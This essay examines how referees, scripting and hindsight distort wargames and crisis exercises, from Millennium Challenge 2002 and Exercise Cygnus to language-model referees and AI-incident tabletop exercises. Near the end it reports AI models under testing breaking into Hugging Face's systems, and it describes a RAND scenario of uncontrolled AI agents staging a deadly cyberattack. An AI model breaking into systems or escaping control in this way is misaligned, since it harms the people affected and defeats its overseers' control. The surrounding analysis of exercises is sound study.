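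Running the exercise more times does not remove the referee's influence. The chance that twenty runs will include no successful shutdown is 58% with the pessimistic referee and under 1% with the optimistic one. The pessimist could well report that twenty cabinets tried a shutdown and none succeeded, which sounds like strong evidence but only reproduces her opinion.

The referee's beliefs can also change which policy looks better. Suppose both referees give a rival plan, repairing the service while it runs, a 10% chance of success. Repair then succeeds nearly four times as often as shutdown under the pessimist, but only about half as often under the optimist.

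Multiplying the chances is correct only if each figure is the chance that a step works given that the earlier steps have worked. A developer competent enough to lock the intruder out will probably also help the hospitals disconnect, so the chances should rise after the first success. A referee who keeps rolling against 30% may make the plan look less likely to succeed than she believes it is.

Wargamers respond that the data are the players' decisions, not the outcomes. Pellegrino warned the forum that if you concentrate on the results of refereeing instead of the players' decisions, you've "got your eye on the wrong ball." Others at the meeting agreed that rulings need only be plausible enough for play to continue. This defence holds for decisions made before the first ruling, but after that the players are responding to a situation the referee has created. For example, a cabinet may call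 in the intelligence services and address the nation if it hears that the shutdown has failed, but may simply end its meeting if it hears that the shutdown has worked. Organisers can partly address this by reporting the decisions made before the first ruling separately from the later ones.

A referee can turn a tentative plan into a decision. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, told the forum about one of the few Cold War games in which players used nuclear weapons. The Soviet side had submitted an order for a pre-emptive strike as a contingency, well before the situation it was meant for, and never had the chance to actually give it. One participant suggested that the referees should have asked the players whether they still wanted the strike, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. The players explained that they could think of nothing else to do,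 and that with more time they might have held back. A historian who counts this game as a case of nuclear use may therefore be recording how the referees handled a draft order rather than a decision by the players to strike.

### Downes-Martin on the impartial referee

Stephen Downes-Martin (2011) argues in *Adjudication* that it is a mistake to regard referees as neutral. In games about battles between small units, physics and long experience supply a range of possible results, and the referee picks one. In an unfamiliar problem, such as an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, nobody has such a range, so the referee has to invent one, choose a result from it and decide what each team will hear about it. Downes-Martin thinks this makes referees the dominant players, although they know no more about the problem than the others do. If their expert advisers did know more, he argues,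 the organisers should have made those advisers the players.

He supports the argument with psychology research. In one study, people in the lowest quarter for skill placed themselves in the second-highest. Other work suggests that older and more experienced people tend to overestimate their control over events. Organisers usually choose senior people to referee, so he expects referees to be confident and often wrong when a problem is new.

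None of this research tested referees. It gives good reason to suspect that they are overconfident, but we can't learn from it how often their rulings are wrong or how far two referees would differ. Applying findings about people who do badly on a test to experts facing a new problem is also a large extrapolation. A hospital manager who has never seen a compromised AI service still knows how long it takes to find paper forms, which should improve her rulings about waiting times, even if it doesn't help with rulings about the intruder.

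Downes-Martin proposes that analysts study referees the way they study players, recording what the referees believed and why they ruled as they did. He also wants analysts to focus on players' beliefs instead of their decisions, because beliefs tend to survive contrary evidence and so may carry over to real life. He calls this a hypothesis, and he adds that analysts cannot just ask people what they believe, because the answers are unreliable.

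A nuclear wargame at the Naval War College in 2009 followed part of his advice. Its organisers compared what each side meant its actions to signal with what the other side understood. Referees' errors weaken this kind of evidence less, because players can genuinely misunderstand each other even if the event that prompted the misunderstanding is implausible. But the referees decided what information each side received, and the organisers did not study the referees' beliefs, so the game did not test his main proposal.

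### Millennium Challenge 2002

Rulings are even harder to interpret when referees also have to keep the exercise on schedule. In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge to test "rapid decisive operations", a concept for fighting future wars quickly, and several supporting ideas. More than 13,500 service members took part at 25 locations, some with real forces and others in computer simulations. The exercise cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

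Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the opposing side in Millennium Challenge 2002, and afterwards told the press that the exercise had been rigged. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), remained classified until 2024. In the scenario, Blue, the American side, moved ships into the Gulf and issued an ultimatum. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack in any case, so he attacked first with aircraft, ships and missiles.

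Two sets of rulings on this attack exist. The exercise's control group decided that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience of surface warfare examined the same attack and counted far more, including several major warships and four amphibious ships. Some of the vessels he listed as out of action appear in the control group's column as fully operational. According to Van Riper, the control group had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise." (JTF stands for joint task force.)

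The computer models were not a neutral standard either. Staff later found that a software fault had kept Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from Red's aircraft. The naval officer then removed all hits by those Red missiles and reduced his count by one ship. Other errors helped Blue, which fired 67 more interceptor missiles than it could have had even if the first 50, due in 2008, had arrived a year early.

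From 29 July, the exercise director gave instructions to Red's forces directly, bypassing Van Riper. Blue had to land real troops on fixed dates, and Red's simulated defences obstructed the landings. The control group told Red's units to switch on their air-defence radars so that Blue could strike them, and to turn off any that survived. The director also refused Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons. On 5 August, the control group had Red's staff script the surrender of two islands because Blue lacked the forces to take all four.

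General Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, defended the exercise at a Pentagon briefing that September. In the transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he said the opposing force was free to think but "not unconstrained". Congress had required both live and simulated forces. The live units were available only briefly because the armed forces needed them for operations after the September 11 attacks, and live troops cannot restart as easily as simulated ones. He also denied that the results had been settled in advance. The command sent only two of the four main concepts forward for approval, holding back effects-based operations and operational net assessment, which Van Riper had also criticised.

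Kernan gives a good reason for putting the ships back into play. The organisers could not send thousands of soldiers home just because a simulated fleet had sunk on the fourth day. But that does not make the later fighting evidence that Blue could defeat a resourceful enemy. In its report on the exercise, the command later acknowledged that the limits on Red had scripted the end state and ensured a Blue victory. The organisers could have kept two records, one of the losses they thought the attack had caused and another of the ships they restored so that training could continue.

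Some findings hold even when an exercise is scripted. Kernan reported that the Blue commander, while flying across the country, stayed in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders and lost communications for only about fifteen minutes as he moved from the aircraft to a ship. The people and equipment were real, so this result did not depend on how many ships the control group had sunk. Rubel would treat this kind of observation like experimental data.

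Van Riper's account also has limits. He led the side that lost, and he calls his assessments subjective. He complained that Blue had made almost no effort to influence opinion, but the control group told him after play that Blue had prepared many such messages, which for some reason never reached his team. His criticism of Blue therefore partly reflected the control group's failure to pass them on. He also concedes, about the surrender of the islands, that the models may have left Red with too many forces. The dispute is strong evidence that control decisions determined the official result of this exercise, but it doesn't show how often referees do the same elsewhere.

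### Remedies and their limits

Separating the roles of designer, referee and analyst would have helped in Millennium Challenge. The control group ruled on losses but also had to deliver a fleet for the next day's landing. An independent referee could have recorded the losses before the director restored the ships. Small exercises rarely have enough staff to separate the roles, and in Intelligence Rising, a game about competing AI developers, the facilitators also rule on outcomes. Course notes on opanalytics.ca, a wargaming website, suggest that a facilitator without specialist knowledge can call on a panel of experts. The organiser of a small exercise can also give the notes from the exercise to an analyst who took no part in the design. Separating the roles does little, however, if all three people work for an employer who wants a particular answer.

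*Written reasons* take less work. For each ruling, the referee can write down her estimate of the chance of success, the main reason for it and any change she makes to keep the exercise on schedule. She should write the number before she rolls the die or announces the result, because people are often unaware of what influenced them and may invent an explanation afterwards. In the shutdown example, a reader could then see whether the success rate came from an estimate of 30% or 60%.

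One of the two teams in Downes-Martin and colleagues' workshop recommends that referees base their rulings on written rules the sponsor has approved. Prior approval makes it harder for the sponsor to reject an unwelcome result. It also gives the sponsor a chance to shape the rules, so an outsider should approve them too.

An organiser can find out how much the choice of referee matters by giving the same transcript to two referees. The second referee should see the orders and the situation up to each ruling, but not the ruling itself. Suppose one referee gives each of the three steps in the shutdown a 35% chance of success, and the other gives each 55%. The plan then succeeds in about 4% of runs under the first referee and 17% under the second, and the report should give both figures. In Millennium Challenge, the naval officer in effect acted as the second referee, and the comparison exposed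 a large gap. Two referees who agree may still share a mistake, especially if they trained in the same service. A second referee also can't show how the players would have responded to a different ruling.

To find out whether a ruling affected the cabinet's decisions, the organiser has to *replay a branch*. Another cabinet starts just after the shutdown order and hears that the order worked, whereas the original cabinet heard that it had failed. If cabinets warn the public in both branches, the warning probably does not depend on the ruling. The replay needs new players and several groups per branch. Ten rulings with two possible results each would create 1,024 paths, so the organiser must choose the one or two rulings that matter most. Even one replay is impractical with live troops, though Millennium Challenge could have repeated its simulated naval battle.

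Outside review works best if it happens both before and after play. A reviewer can first check whether the rules allow the plan to fail, and later whether the rulings followed those rules. Van Riper's report is a useful model in one respect, because he rated how much each restriction would affect the assessment. He considered the one-sided news coverage a minor problem and the loss of an independent-thinking enemy a very significant one. But for 22 years, few people outside the armed forces could read these ratings. The declassification request, made in 2013, took eleven years and went through five agencies, according to the National Security Archive.

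If there are no past cases of hospitals disconnecting from a compromised AI service, the reviewer's estimate of 45% is also a guess. She can still insist that the report show how its conclusions change between 30% and 60%, and drop any that hold only at one end of that range.

### Language models as referees

Language models make it possible to repeat rulings at very little cost. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, a program from the laboratory of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies. People or language models can fill any role, including the referee's. When a model is the referee, the program collects each player's plan in prose and prompts the model to combine the plans into a story of what happens over a set period, such as the next month. Adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences"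 to the prompt also produces events that no player ordered, such as riots.

Hogan and Brennen tested whether the players' attitudes affected the story. Two simulated leaders disputed a province. The instructions made each leader either a dove, who wanted to avoid war at all costs, or a hawk, who would accept war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with one of each, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. The rise from 4 to 14 is too large to put down to chance, but a gap as large as that between 1 and 4 would arise by chance about a third of the time. Lamparth and colleagues had found that descriptions of players barely changed a model's decisions, but their players chose from a fixed list.

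The result shows that the system can carry a player's stated goal through to the outcome. It is much weaker evidence about real leaders, because the hawks' instructions mentioned starting a war, and Hogan and Brennen warn against relying on the raw frequencies. They varied the players and kept the referee's instructions the same. An organiser who wants to know how much the referee matters should instead submit one fixed set of plans many times and vary the wording of the referee's instructions, with and without the sentence about unexpected consequences.

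When the rulings were poor, the model usually repeated itself from move to move or invented plans that the players had not made. An invented plan does more harm than an implausible outcome. If the model writes that the cabinet warned the public when the players gave no such order, an analyst may record a decision that no player took. Someone has to check each ruling against the players' orders. Organisers also need to test the particular model they use as referee, as they do with model players.

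Some of Snow Globe's speed comes from leaving out the referee. In its simulation of HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise on AI incidents, one simulated player stands in for a group, draws an incident at random and responds to a series of random injects. The simulation takes less than a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for people. The injects do not depend on the responses, so the exercise can collect ideas for handling an incident but cannot show whether they would work.

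AI models are consistent referees in a limited sense. They don't get tired or defer to high-ranking players, and every group can use the same model with the same instructions. But if the model tends to treat shutdowns as easy, every institute that uses it will get optimistic results, and their agreement will look like successful replication. Two human referees might at least make different mistakes. Players may also challenge a model less. War on the Rocks points out that players can debate a human referee's reasoning but often accept a computer's ruling without question.

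The CIA has since used Snow Globe for a different purpose, to learn how people and conversational AI can work together on intelligence tasks. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes this joint project with In-Q-Tel, in which people played alongside or against simulated characters. Even if the project succeeded, it would not show that a model's rulings match what happens in the world.

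For the hospital exercise, a language model would be safer as a second referee than as the only one. After each run, the organisers could give it the orders, without the human referee's rulings, and ask it to estimate the chance that each step would succeed. Where its estimate differs widely from her ruling, two people who know hospitals could review the ruling and decide whether to replay that branch.

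## Exercises compared with the crises that followed

A referee's estimate of how hospitals would cope with a shutdown is a guess until hospitals face a similar failure. Occasionally the real event follows an exercise, and analysts can compare the two. Because the exercise came first, nobody could have adjusted it to fit the outcome, unlike a disguised replay, whose designers already know what happened.

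Comparing an exercise with the crisis that followed involves asking whether the exercise foresaw the problem, whether the players behaved as real officials later did, and whether anyone acted on the findings. These questions are separate, because an exercise may identify the right problem even though its players do things that no official later did, and officials may ignore a correct finding.

### The Sigma games on Vietnam

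In the 1960s the Joint War Games Agency, which ran political-military games for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeatedly simulated the conflict in Vietnam. Its *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a game held from 6 to 9 April 1964 to test strategies that the United States was considering for an escalating war. Three teams of about fifteen people from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies made two moves each, and referees used their own judgement to decide the results.

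The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965, had more than half a million troops in the South by 1968, and failed to prevent the North's victory in 1975. If the games ended in a quagmire, as the Harvard Political Review reports, their general warning was right, but "quagmire" fits most wars that last longer than planned. A prediction that a year of bombing would not stop the North from sending troops south would have been more specific, and could have been checked in the spring of 1966. The games' outcome also depended on the American officials who played the other sides and judged the results, so it partly reflects what those officials already believed about North Vietnam's resolve.

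Only the early games can count as forecasts. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*, that game ran from 26 to 30 July 1965. On 28 July, President Johnson announced that he was raising American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000. The players ranked from lieutenant colonel to major general, with civilians of similar standing, well below the people making the real decision that week. More senior officials played in September 1966, according to the agency's *SIGMA I-66 Final Report*, but by then the bombing had gone on for eighteen months.

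The games are also weak evidence about whether players behaved like real leaders. If the American team escalated in April 1964, it was testing a strategy it had been given, so the later escalation by the government does not show that the players anticipated the government's choices.

The file containing the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) also holds an invitation to McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, and his acceptance. This does not prove that Bundy took part or read the critique of the April game, but it casts doubt on the usual story that the warning never reached Johnson's administration. It suggests that people close to the president knew about the games and may have favoured escalation for reasons the games left out, such as the political damage of appearing to lose a war.

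### Exercise Cygnus and COVID-19

From 18 to 20 October 2016, the British government tested the country's readiness for a pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the published version of a 2017 report, describes a scenario set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. Up to half the population could catch the disease, 200,000 to 400,000 could die, and the vaccine had not arrived. More than 950 people took part, as far as possible from their usual workplaces. Ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, and the health secretary chaired one of them. Cygnus was therefore much closer to a real response than an exercise in which a junior official plays the prime minister.

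Public Health England concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", and listed 22 lessons. Many would apply to almost any emergency. For example, plans were out of date, national bodies gave the public conflicting messages, and local responders could not keep up with requests for information.

The findings on social care were more specific. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into care homes, but local responders doubted that the homes could take them. They could not count the available places because private companies ran much of the sector. In March 2020, the health service told hospitals to discharge patients who were fit to leave, and many went to care homes. When the Cygnus report leaked that May, *The Guardian* presented it as a warning of the care home crisis, according to BreakingNews.ie's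 *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* (2020). This was only partly right, because the local responders were worried about care homes' capacity, whereas the disaster of 2020 was that the virus got into the homes. An official who had followed the report's suggestions and arranged for hotel rooms and retired nurses would still have had to work out that patients needed testing before they left hospital.

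The claim about protective equipment is weaker still. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic*, repeating a newspaper story from March 2020, lists shortages of protective equipment, critical care beds and morgue space among the problems that Cygnus exposed. Hospital capacity and excess deaths are among the 22 lessons, but none of the lessons is about protective equipment, which comes up in passing in a suggestion that retired nurses could help to open more distribution points. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* notes that the subject arose in other exercises and in the preparations for Cygnus, so the newspaper may have had a good source. But shortages were in the news every day, which could also have made a minor remark look like a major finding.

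On the second question, Cygnus did poorly. The main policy decision in the exercise was to move to population-based triage, in which doctors ration treatment according to patients' chances once staff and equipment run out. In March 2020, ministers ordered people to stay at home. The Inquiry found that no British exercise had practised lockdowns, mandatory distancing, mass testing or mass contact tracing, and that Cygnus gave players no chance to stop the virus early on. The exercise also started too late to cover the first weeks, when delay matters most. NEN's *COVID verdict* reports that the Inquiry later judged the real response "too little, too late". Some behaviour did match. NHS England suspended all planned surgery in the exercise and told hospitals to postpone non-urgent operations in March 2020, but almost any health service short of beds would have done the same.

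The lockdown also makes the exercise's main conclusion harder to judge. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *News* (2026), its chair, Heather Hallett, concludes that the healthcare systems "came close to collapse" but coped. They might have collapsed if the virus had spread as freely as the flu in Cygnus. The exercise's conclusion was about a situation that ministers prevented, so the pandemic neither confirmed nor refuted it.

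Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held in February 2016, addressed the questions of early 2020 more directly than Cygnus did. Its players dealt with an outbreak of MERS, which, like COVID-19, is caused by a coronavirus. The simulated outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The players asked about South Korea, which had quarantined some 17,000 people during a real MERS outbreak, and discussed isolating people in hotels. Their twelve proposed actions included a plan to expand testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Cygnus became famous because it was large and its damning report leaked. The association representing English and Welsh councils did not hear of Alice until autumn 2022.

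### Ignored findings and useful ones

The health department never assigned the actions from Alice to anyone, and did not complete all of them. After Cygnus, the government set up a board to put the lessons into practice, but the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when many officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* states that the government has "taken forward" actions on all 22. Both statements can be true, because starting work on a lesson counts as taking it forward. One lesson about expanding health services led to another exercise, Pica, which was held in September 2018 and dealt with primary care, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

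Secrecy only partly explains the inaction. Lambert reports in the *New Statesman* that, a month after the exercise, England's chief medical officer described its failings at a conference in Doha. The Inquiry blames scarce staff, bureaucracy and the loss of knowledge as officials changed jobs, though it also criticises the lack of openness. It found that exercises and their reports had become an end in themselves.

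This is strong evidence that the British government used exercises badly, but it has no bearing on whether Cygnus was valid. A government can ignore a correct finding or act promptly on a false one.

A warning can look wrong because officials acted on it. Cygnus showed that the government needed emergency legislation, and officials had drafted a bill by January 2020. PoliticsHome reports that this draft formed the basis of the coronavirus law that Parliament passed in March. The exercise had therefore helped to prevent a crisis over missing legal powers. Judging exercises by how many of their warnings came true favours those whose warnings officials ignored.

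### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held Crimson Contagion from 13 to 16 August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations. In the scenario, tourists carried a new strain of bird flu from China around the world, and play began 47 days after the first American case. Players received forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

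HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October 2019, before anyone had identified the new coronavirus, so hindsight could not have influenced it. The table compares some findings from the final version, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), with what happened in 2020.

| Finding | What happened in 2020 | Quality of the match |
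|---|---|---|
| HHS must lead the response but has no means of directing other agencies | In March the White House put FEMA, the emergency agency, in charge of operations | Specific and largely right |
| The country cannot make enough masks, and other buyers will compete for imports | Hospitals ran short of masks while states and countries bid against each other | Specific to a pandemic, and right |
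| Staff lack the laptops and secure connections to work from home | Many offices had the same problem | Right, but true of any crisis that closes offices |
| A nationwide emergency declaration under disaster law is unlikely | President Trump made one on 13 March | Specific and wrong |
| Extra money from Congress can often take two months or more | Congress approved $8.3 billion within two weeks of the request | Too pessimistic in this case |

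Crimson Contagion's findings therefore matched more of the real difficulties than Cygnus's did, but the role-play itself may have contributed little to this. HHS already knew from earlier outbreaks that the government was poorly prepared for emergencies in which an agency other than FEMA led the response, and it designed the exercise to examine that problem. It wrote that the exercise "confirmed" gaps in authority and capability. A well-informed official could have written much the same findings without taking part in an exercise. The key findings also don't mention a faulty diagnostic test, which was one of the most damaging American failures of February 2020.

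The players' behaviour is harder to compare. In the scenario, the health secretary had already declared an emergency and the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic by the time play started. So the players did not have to decide whether to believe the first reports from abroad, or how much economic damage to risk while the number of cases was still small. But in both the exercise and March 2020, states closed schools at different times and confused one another.

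HuffPost, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. It had little time, since the draft appeared about three months before the first American case. Some gaps were much older than the exercise, though, and governments had closed few of them without a real outbreak to prompt them. *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a *Times* article reprinted by Pulse Uganda, reports that Congress provided $5.4 billion after the Ebola outbreak of 2014, and that some of it went to the office that later ran Crimson Contagion.

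### Why remembered successes mislead

HuffPost found "eerie similarities" between the exercise and the pandemic, such as a virus that began in China and spread through travel. The designers wrote these details into the scenario, so they aren't evidence of how well the players' decisions predict those of officials. The death toll shows how easily such similarities arise. American deaths from COVID-19 passed the scenario's 586,000 in May 2021, so a comparison made that month would have found a close match, but a year later the toll passed one million.

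*Exercises are forgotten when the crises they rehearsed never happen.* According to the Joint War Games Agency, senior or cabinet-level games usually took place three or four times a year, or 30 to 40 times a decade. People remember the ones on Vietnam because the war followed. Experts advising the UK Covid-19 Inquiry looked at a sample of twelve British exercises from 2007 to 2018, including Valverde, Typhon and Cerberus, names most people would not recognise. To learn how often exercises predict real problems, a researcher would have to start from a full list of exercises, including those whose crises never happened.

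Long reports also make matches likely. Suppose that each of the 22 lessons in a report has a 20% chance of fitting whatever crisis comes next, simply because it is broadly worded. If the lessons are independent, the chance that at least one fits is

1 − 0.8²² = 0.993

and on average four or five will fit. A journalist who quotes the best two may be entirely accurate and still give a false impression of the whole report.

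With hindsight, readers in 2020 took a warning that care homes lacked capacity as a warning about infection, and a remark about distribution points as a warning of shortages. Officials in 2017 had no way to tell which of the 22 lessons would matter.

### What past games got wrong

In *Professional Wargaming* (2020), John Curry, who republishes declassified wargames, compares several sets of rules that Western armies used or funded between 1976 and 1984. In one example, a Soviet tank fires at a stationary British tank 750 metres away. The British rules give it a 96% chance of destroying the target with a single shot, while one American set gives it 6% over thirty seconds. Even without data from battle, we can tell that at least one set was badly wrong. A player using the British rules would learn never to leave cover, while one using the American rules might drive straight across open ground.

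Curry also checks Admiral Nimitz's claim that only the kamikaze attacks had surprised a navy trained on the Naval War College's games. The College's 1936 rules were written for a decisive battle between big ships, fought mostly in daylight and with aircraft in a minor role. Air power dominated the actual Pacific war, which involved many smaller actions, often at night. The rules also left out a Japanese torpedo with a 20,000-metre range, because American intelligence did not know about it. Curry cautions that rules alone do not show what the students played or learned, and he still considers the games very useful.

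His review cannot show what share of games were wrong. He chose examples from the games he could obtain, and some are hobby games. He argues that until the mid-1970s a Soviet attack on Western Europe would have run out of supplies within three days for lack of trucks, and that the wargames of the time did not account for this. But most of the relevant professional games are still classified or lost, and some of those may have accounted for it. He calls for studies of large samples, especially of political-military games.

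One of Curry's examples is a 2003 board game based on the assumption that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops into Ukraine and that NATO would send as many to oppose them. In 2020, when the war consisted mainly of fighting between small units in the east, Curry called these assumptions about its scale completely wrong. Two years later Russia invaded with at least that many troops, though NATO sent none. Whether the game counts as wrong about scale depends on when it is checked, which is a good reason to attach a date to every forecast.

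### Whether emergency exercises improve real performance

Most emergency exercises are meant to improve a response rather than predict it, so the test is whether organisations that held exercises did better in a real emergency than they would have done without them. Combining the results of many exercises to answer this is difficult because the records are uneven. According to the US National Academies, several agencies require after-action reports, but there is no standard method for conducting the reviews or recording their findings. Fear of legal liability also discourages candour.

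The usual outcome measures are weak too. In Crimson Contagion, evaluators kept logs and compared the players' decisions with official plans, and players filled in feedback forms. Such records can show that people followed the plan and found the exercise worthwhile, but not whether anyone would respond faster or save more lives. Performance in an exercise may also be a poor guide to performance in danger. Curry cites research by David Rowland, who found that soldiers shot about ten times worse in battle than in realistic exercises, and about ten times worse in those exercises than on a firing range.

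Better measures would come from the emergency itself, such as the hours between the first alert and the first instruction to hospitals. Researchers also need a comparison group, and Cygnus happens to provide one. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the bodies that coordinate emergency planning in each area, took part. With groups of 8 and 34, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least

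2.8 × √(1/8 + 1/34) = 1.1

standard deviations, which is a very large effect. The comparison could also mislead, because six of the eight had already exercised their pandemic plans since 2014 and may have been better prepared from the start. A government could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which half of the forums hold an exercise this year and which half wait until next year, then testing both halves with the same unannounced drill in between.

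Frequent real events make learning much easier. During the Second World War, Captain Gilbert Roberts and his staff in Britain re-enacted submarine attacks on convoys to develop better tactics, which they taught to escort ship commanders. Reports from sea then showed whether the tactics worked. Pandemics are too rare for this, so pandemic planners have to learn more from each one.

### A scoring method fixed in advance

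Organisers can make later comparisons much fairer by writing their findings as forecasts that each name an event, a time limit and a probability. For the hospital exercise, they might rewrite three typical findings as follows.

| Usual wording | Wording that outsiders can score |
|---|---|
| Legal responsibilities were unclear | In the next national failure of an AI health service, ministers will need more than a day to establish who may suspend it (70%) |
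| Communication with the developer needs to improve | The press will report the fault before the developer tells the health ministry (40%) |
| The cabinet favoured an early shutdown | Ministers will suspend the service within 24 hours of learning of a death (60%) |

The organisers then deposit the list with an outside body and set an expiry date, perhaps five years away. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has recommended part of this system. It said governments should publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six months, and keep both in a single archive, with exceptions for national security.

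When a relevant event occurs, people who had no part in the exercise judge each forecast. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the first two forecasts in the table come true and the third does not, the score is

(0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.27

This score is slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time. Three forecasts about one event are far too few to draw a conclusion from, so the outside body would have to pool many exercises. It should also collect forecasts from similar officials who read the scenario but did not play. If the readers score as well as the players, playing the scenario added nothing, though the scenario itself may have been informative.

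The judges should record foresight, behaviour and follow-up separately. In the table, the first two forecasts are about problems and the third is about what ministers would do. To record follow-up, the judges need a list of promised actions and deadlines. If the government has fixed a problem in the meantime, they should mark that forecast "not tested" instead of counting it as a miss.

Older reports contain no probabilities, but outsiders can still check whether their findings were specific. They could mix the 22 lessons from Cygnus with 22 from a flood exercise, remove the words that give away the subject, and ask judges which lessons describe the response to COVID-19. If 12 of the Cygnus lessons fit but so do 10 of the flood lessons, most of the apparent foresight comes from vague wording. Judges could run the same test on AI exercises whose reports came out before the AI incidents of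 2026, as long as they use the findings as first published.

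## Simulated AI incidents with officials and companies

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By then, organisers in the United States and Europe had run simulated AI crises with officials and company staff and published most of their findings. Readers can compare the findings published before the incident with what happened, knowing that nobody reworded them afterwards.

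CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises with companies and other agencies. CISA used the exercises to prepare a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents.

RAND runs a larger series called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a contested term for AI that could match people at every intellectual task. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a race with China to build it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a virus made with AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the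 Societal Warfare Games* covers a Chinese campaign to exploit American anger about AI.

RAND's European branch worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, to hold exercises for senior officials in three countries. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes these exercises.

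| Exercise | Runs | Players | Crisis | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | 2 | About 150 specialists from companies and governments in total | Security incidents involving AI systems | A playbook for voluntary information sharing |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Included experienced policymakers | China puts $200 billion into AGI, then an American company claims to have built it | Advice depended on how much players thought being first was worth |
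| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50, including 17 current or former officials | AI agents turn out to be behind a deadly cyberattack | Gaps in attribution and shutdown planning |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 officials, analysts and specialists | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic | Early warning of outbreaks as the most urgent need |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | Former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers | China exploits unrest over AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | Slow attribution and weak links between federal and state officials |
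| European exercises | 3, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France | 15 to 20 senior officials in each | Criminals exploit a state-backed AI model | No agreed crisis threshold, and dependence on the developer for information |

### CISA's two exercises

The first exercise, held in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, lasted four hours and involved more than 50 people, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) lists OpenAI, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency among the participants. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the agency had learned whom to contact at the companies in an AI incident, and that the companies had learned whom to contact in government. These contacts are easy to check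 by phone, but they go out of date when people change jobs.

The second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. In Bartels's terms this was an evaluation game, so its value as evidence depends on the standard the organisers used and on what failed. CISA has published its exercise scenarios, so others can repeat them. When it released the playbook, CISA credited participants in both exercises with shaping it. Their involvement is a reason to expect sensible advice, but it doesn't show whether companies that follow the playbook share information sooner.

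Sharing information under the playbook is voluntary, and the companies in the exercise had chosen to take part, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a company would do if it had something embarrassing to report. None of the four objectives CISA lists mentions a company discovering that its own model is the attacker.

### Two hours of Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each group played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The exercise took two hours and required no preparation.

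In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a cyberattack against vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the government cannot tell who is responsible. The players discuss possible culprits and the courses of action prepared by their fictional staff, then recommend a response.

The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that AI agents, programs that can act without instructions at each step, carried out the attack. No one controls these agents, which have taken over factories and are still spreading. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate. The players review their first recommendations and decide what to advise now.

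The organisers asked only for light role-play. Players represented the interests of their assigned office, but did not have to put those interests first or imitate anyone who had held the post. For example, a player acting as Treasury secretary could put her own judgement ahead of the Treasury's interests.

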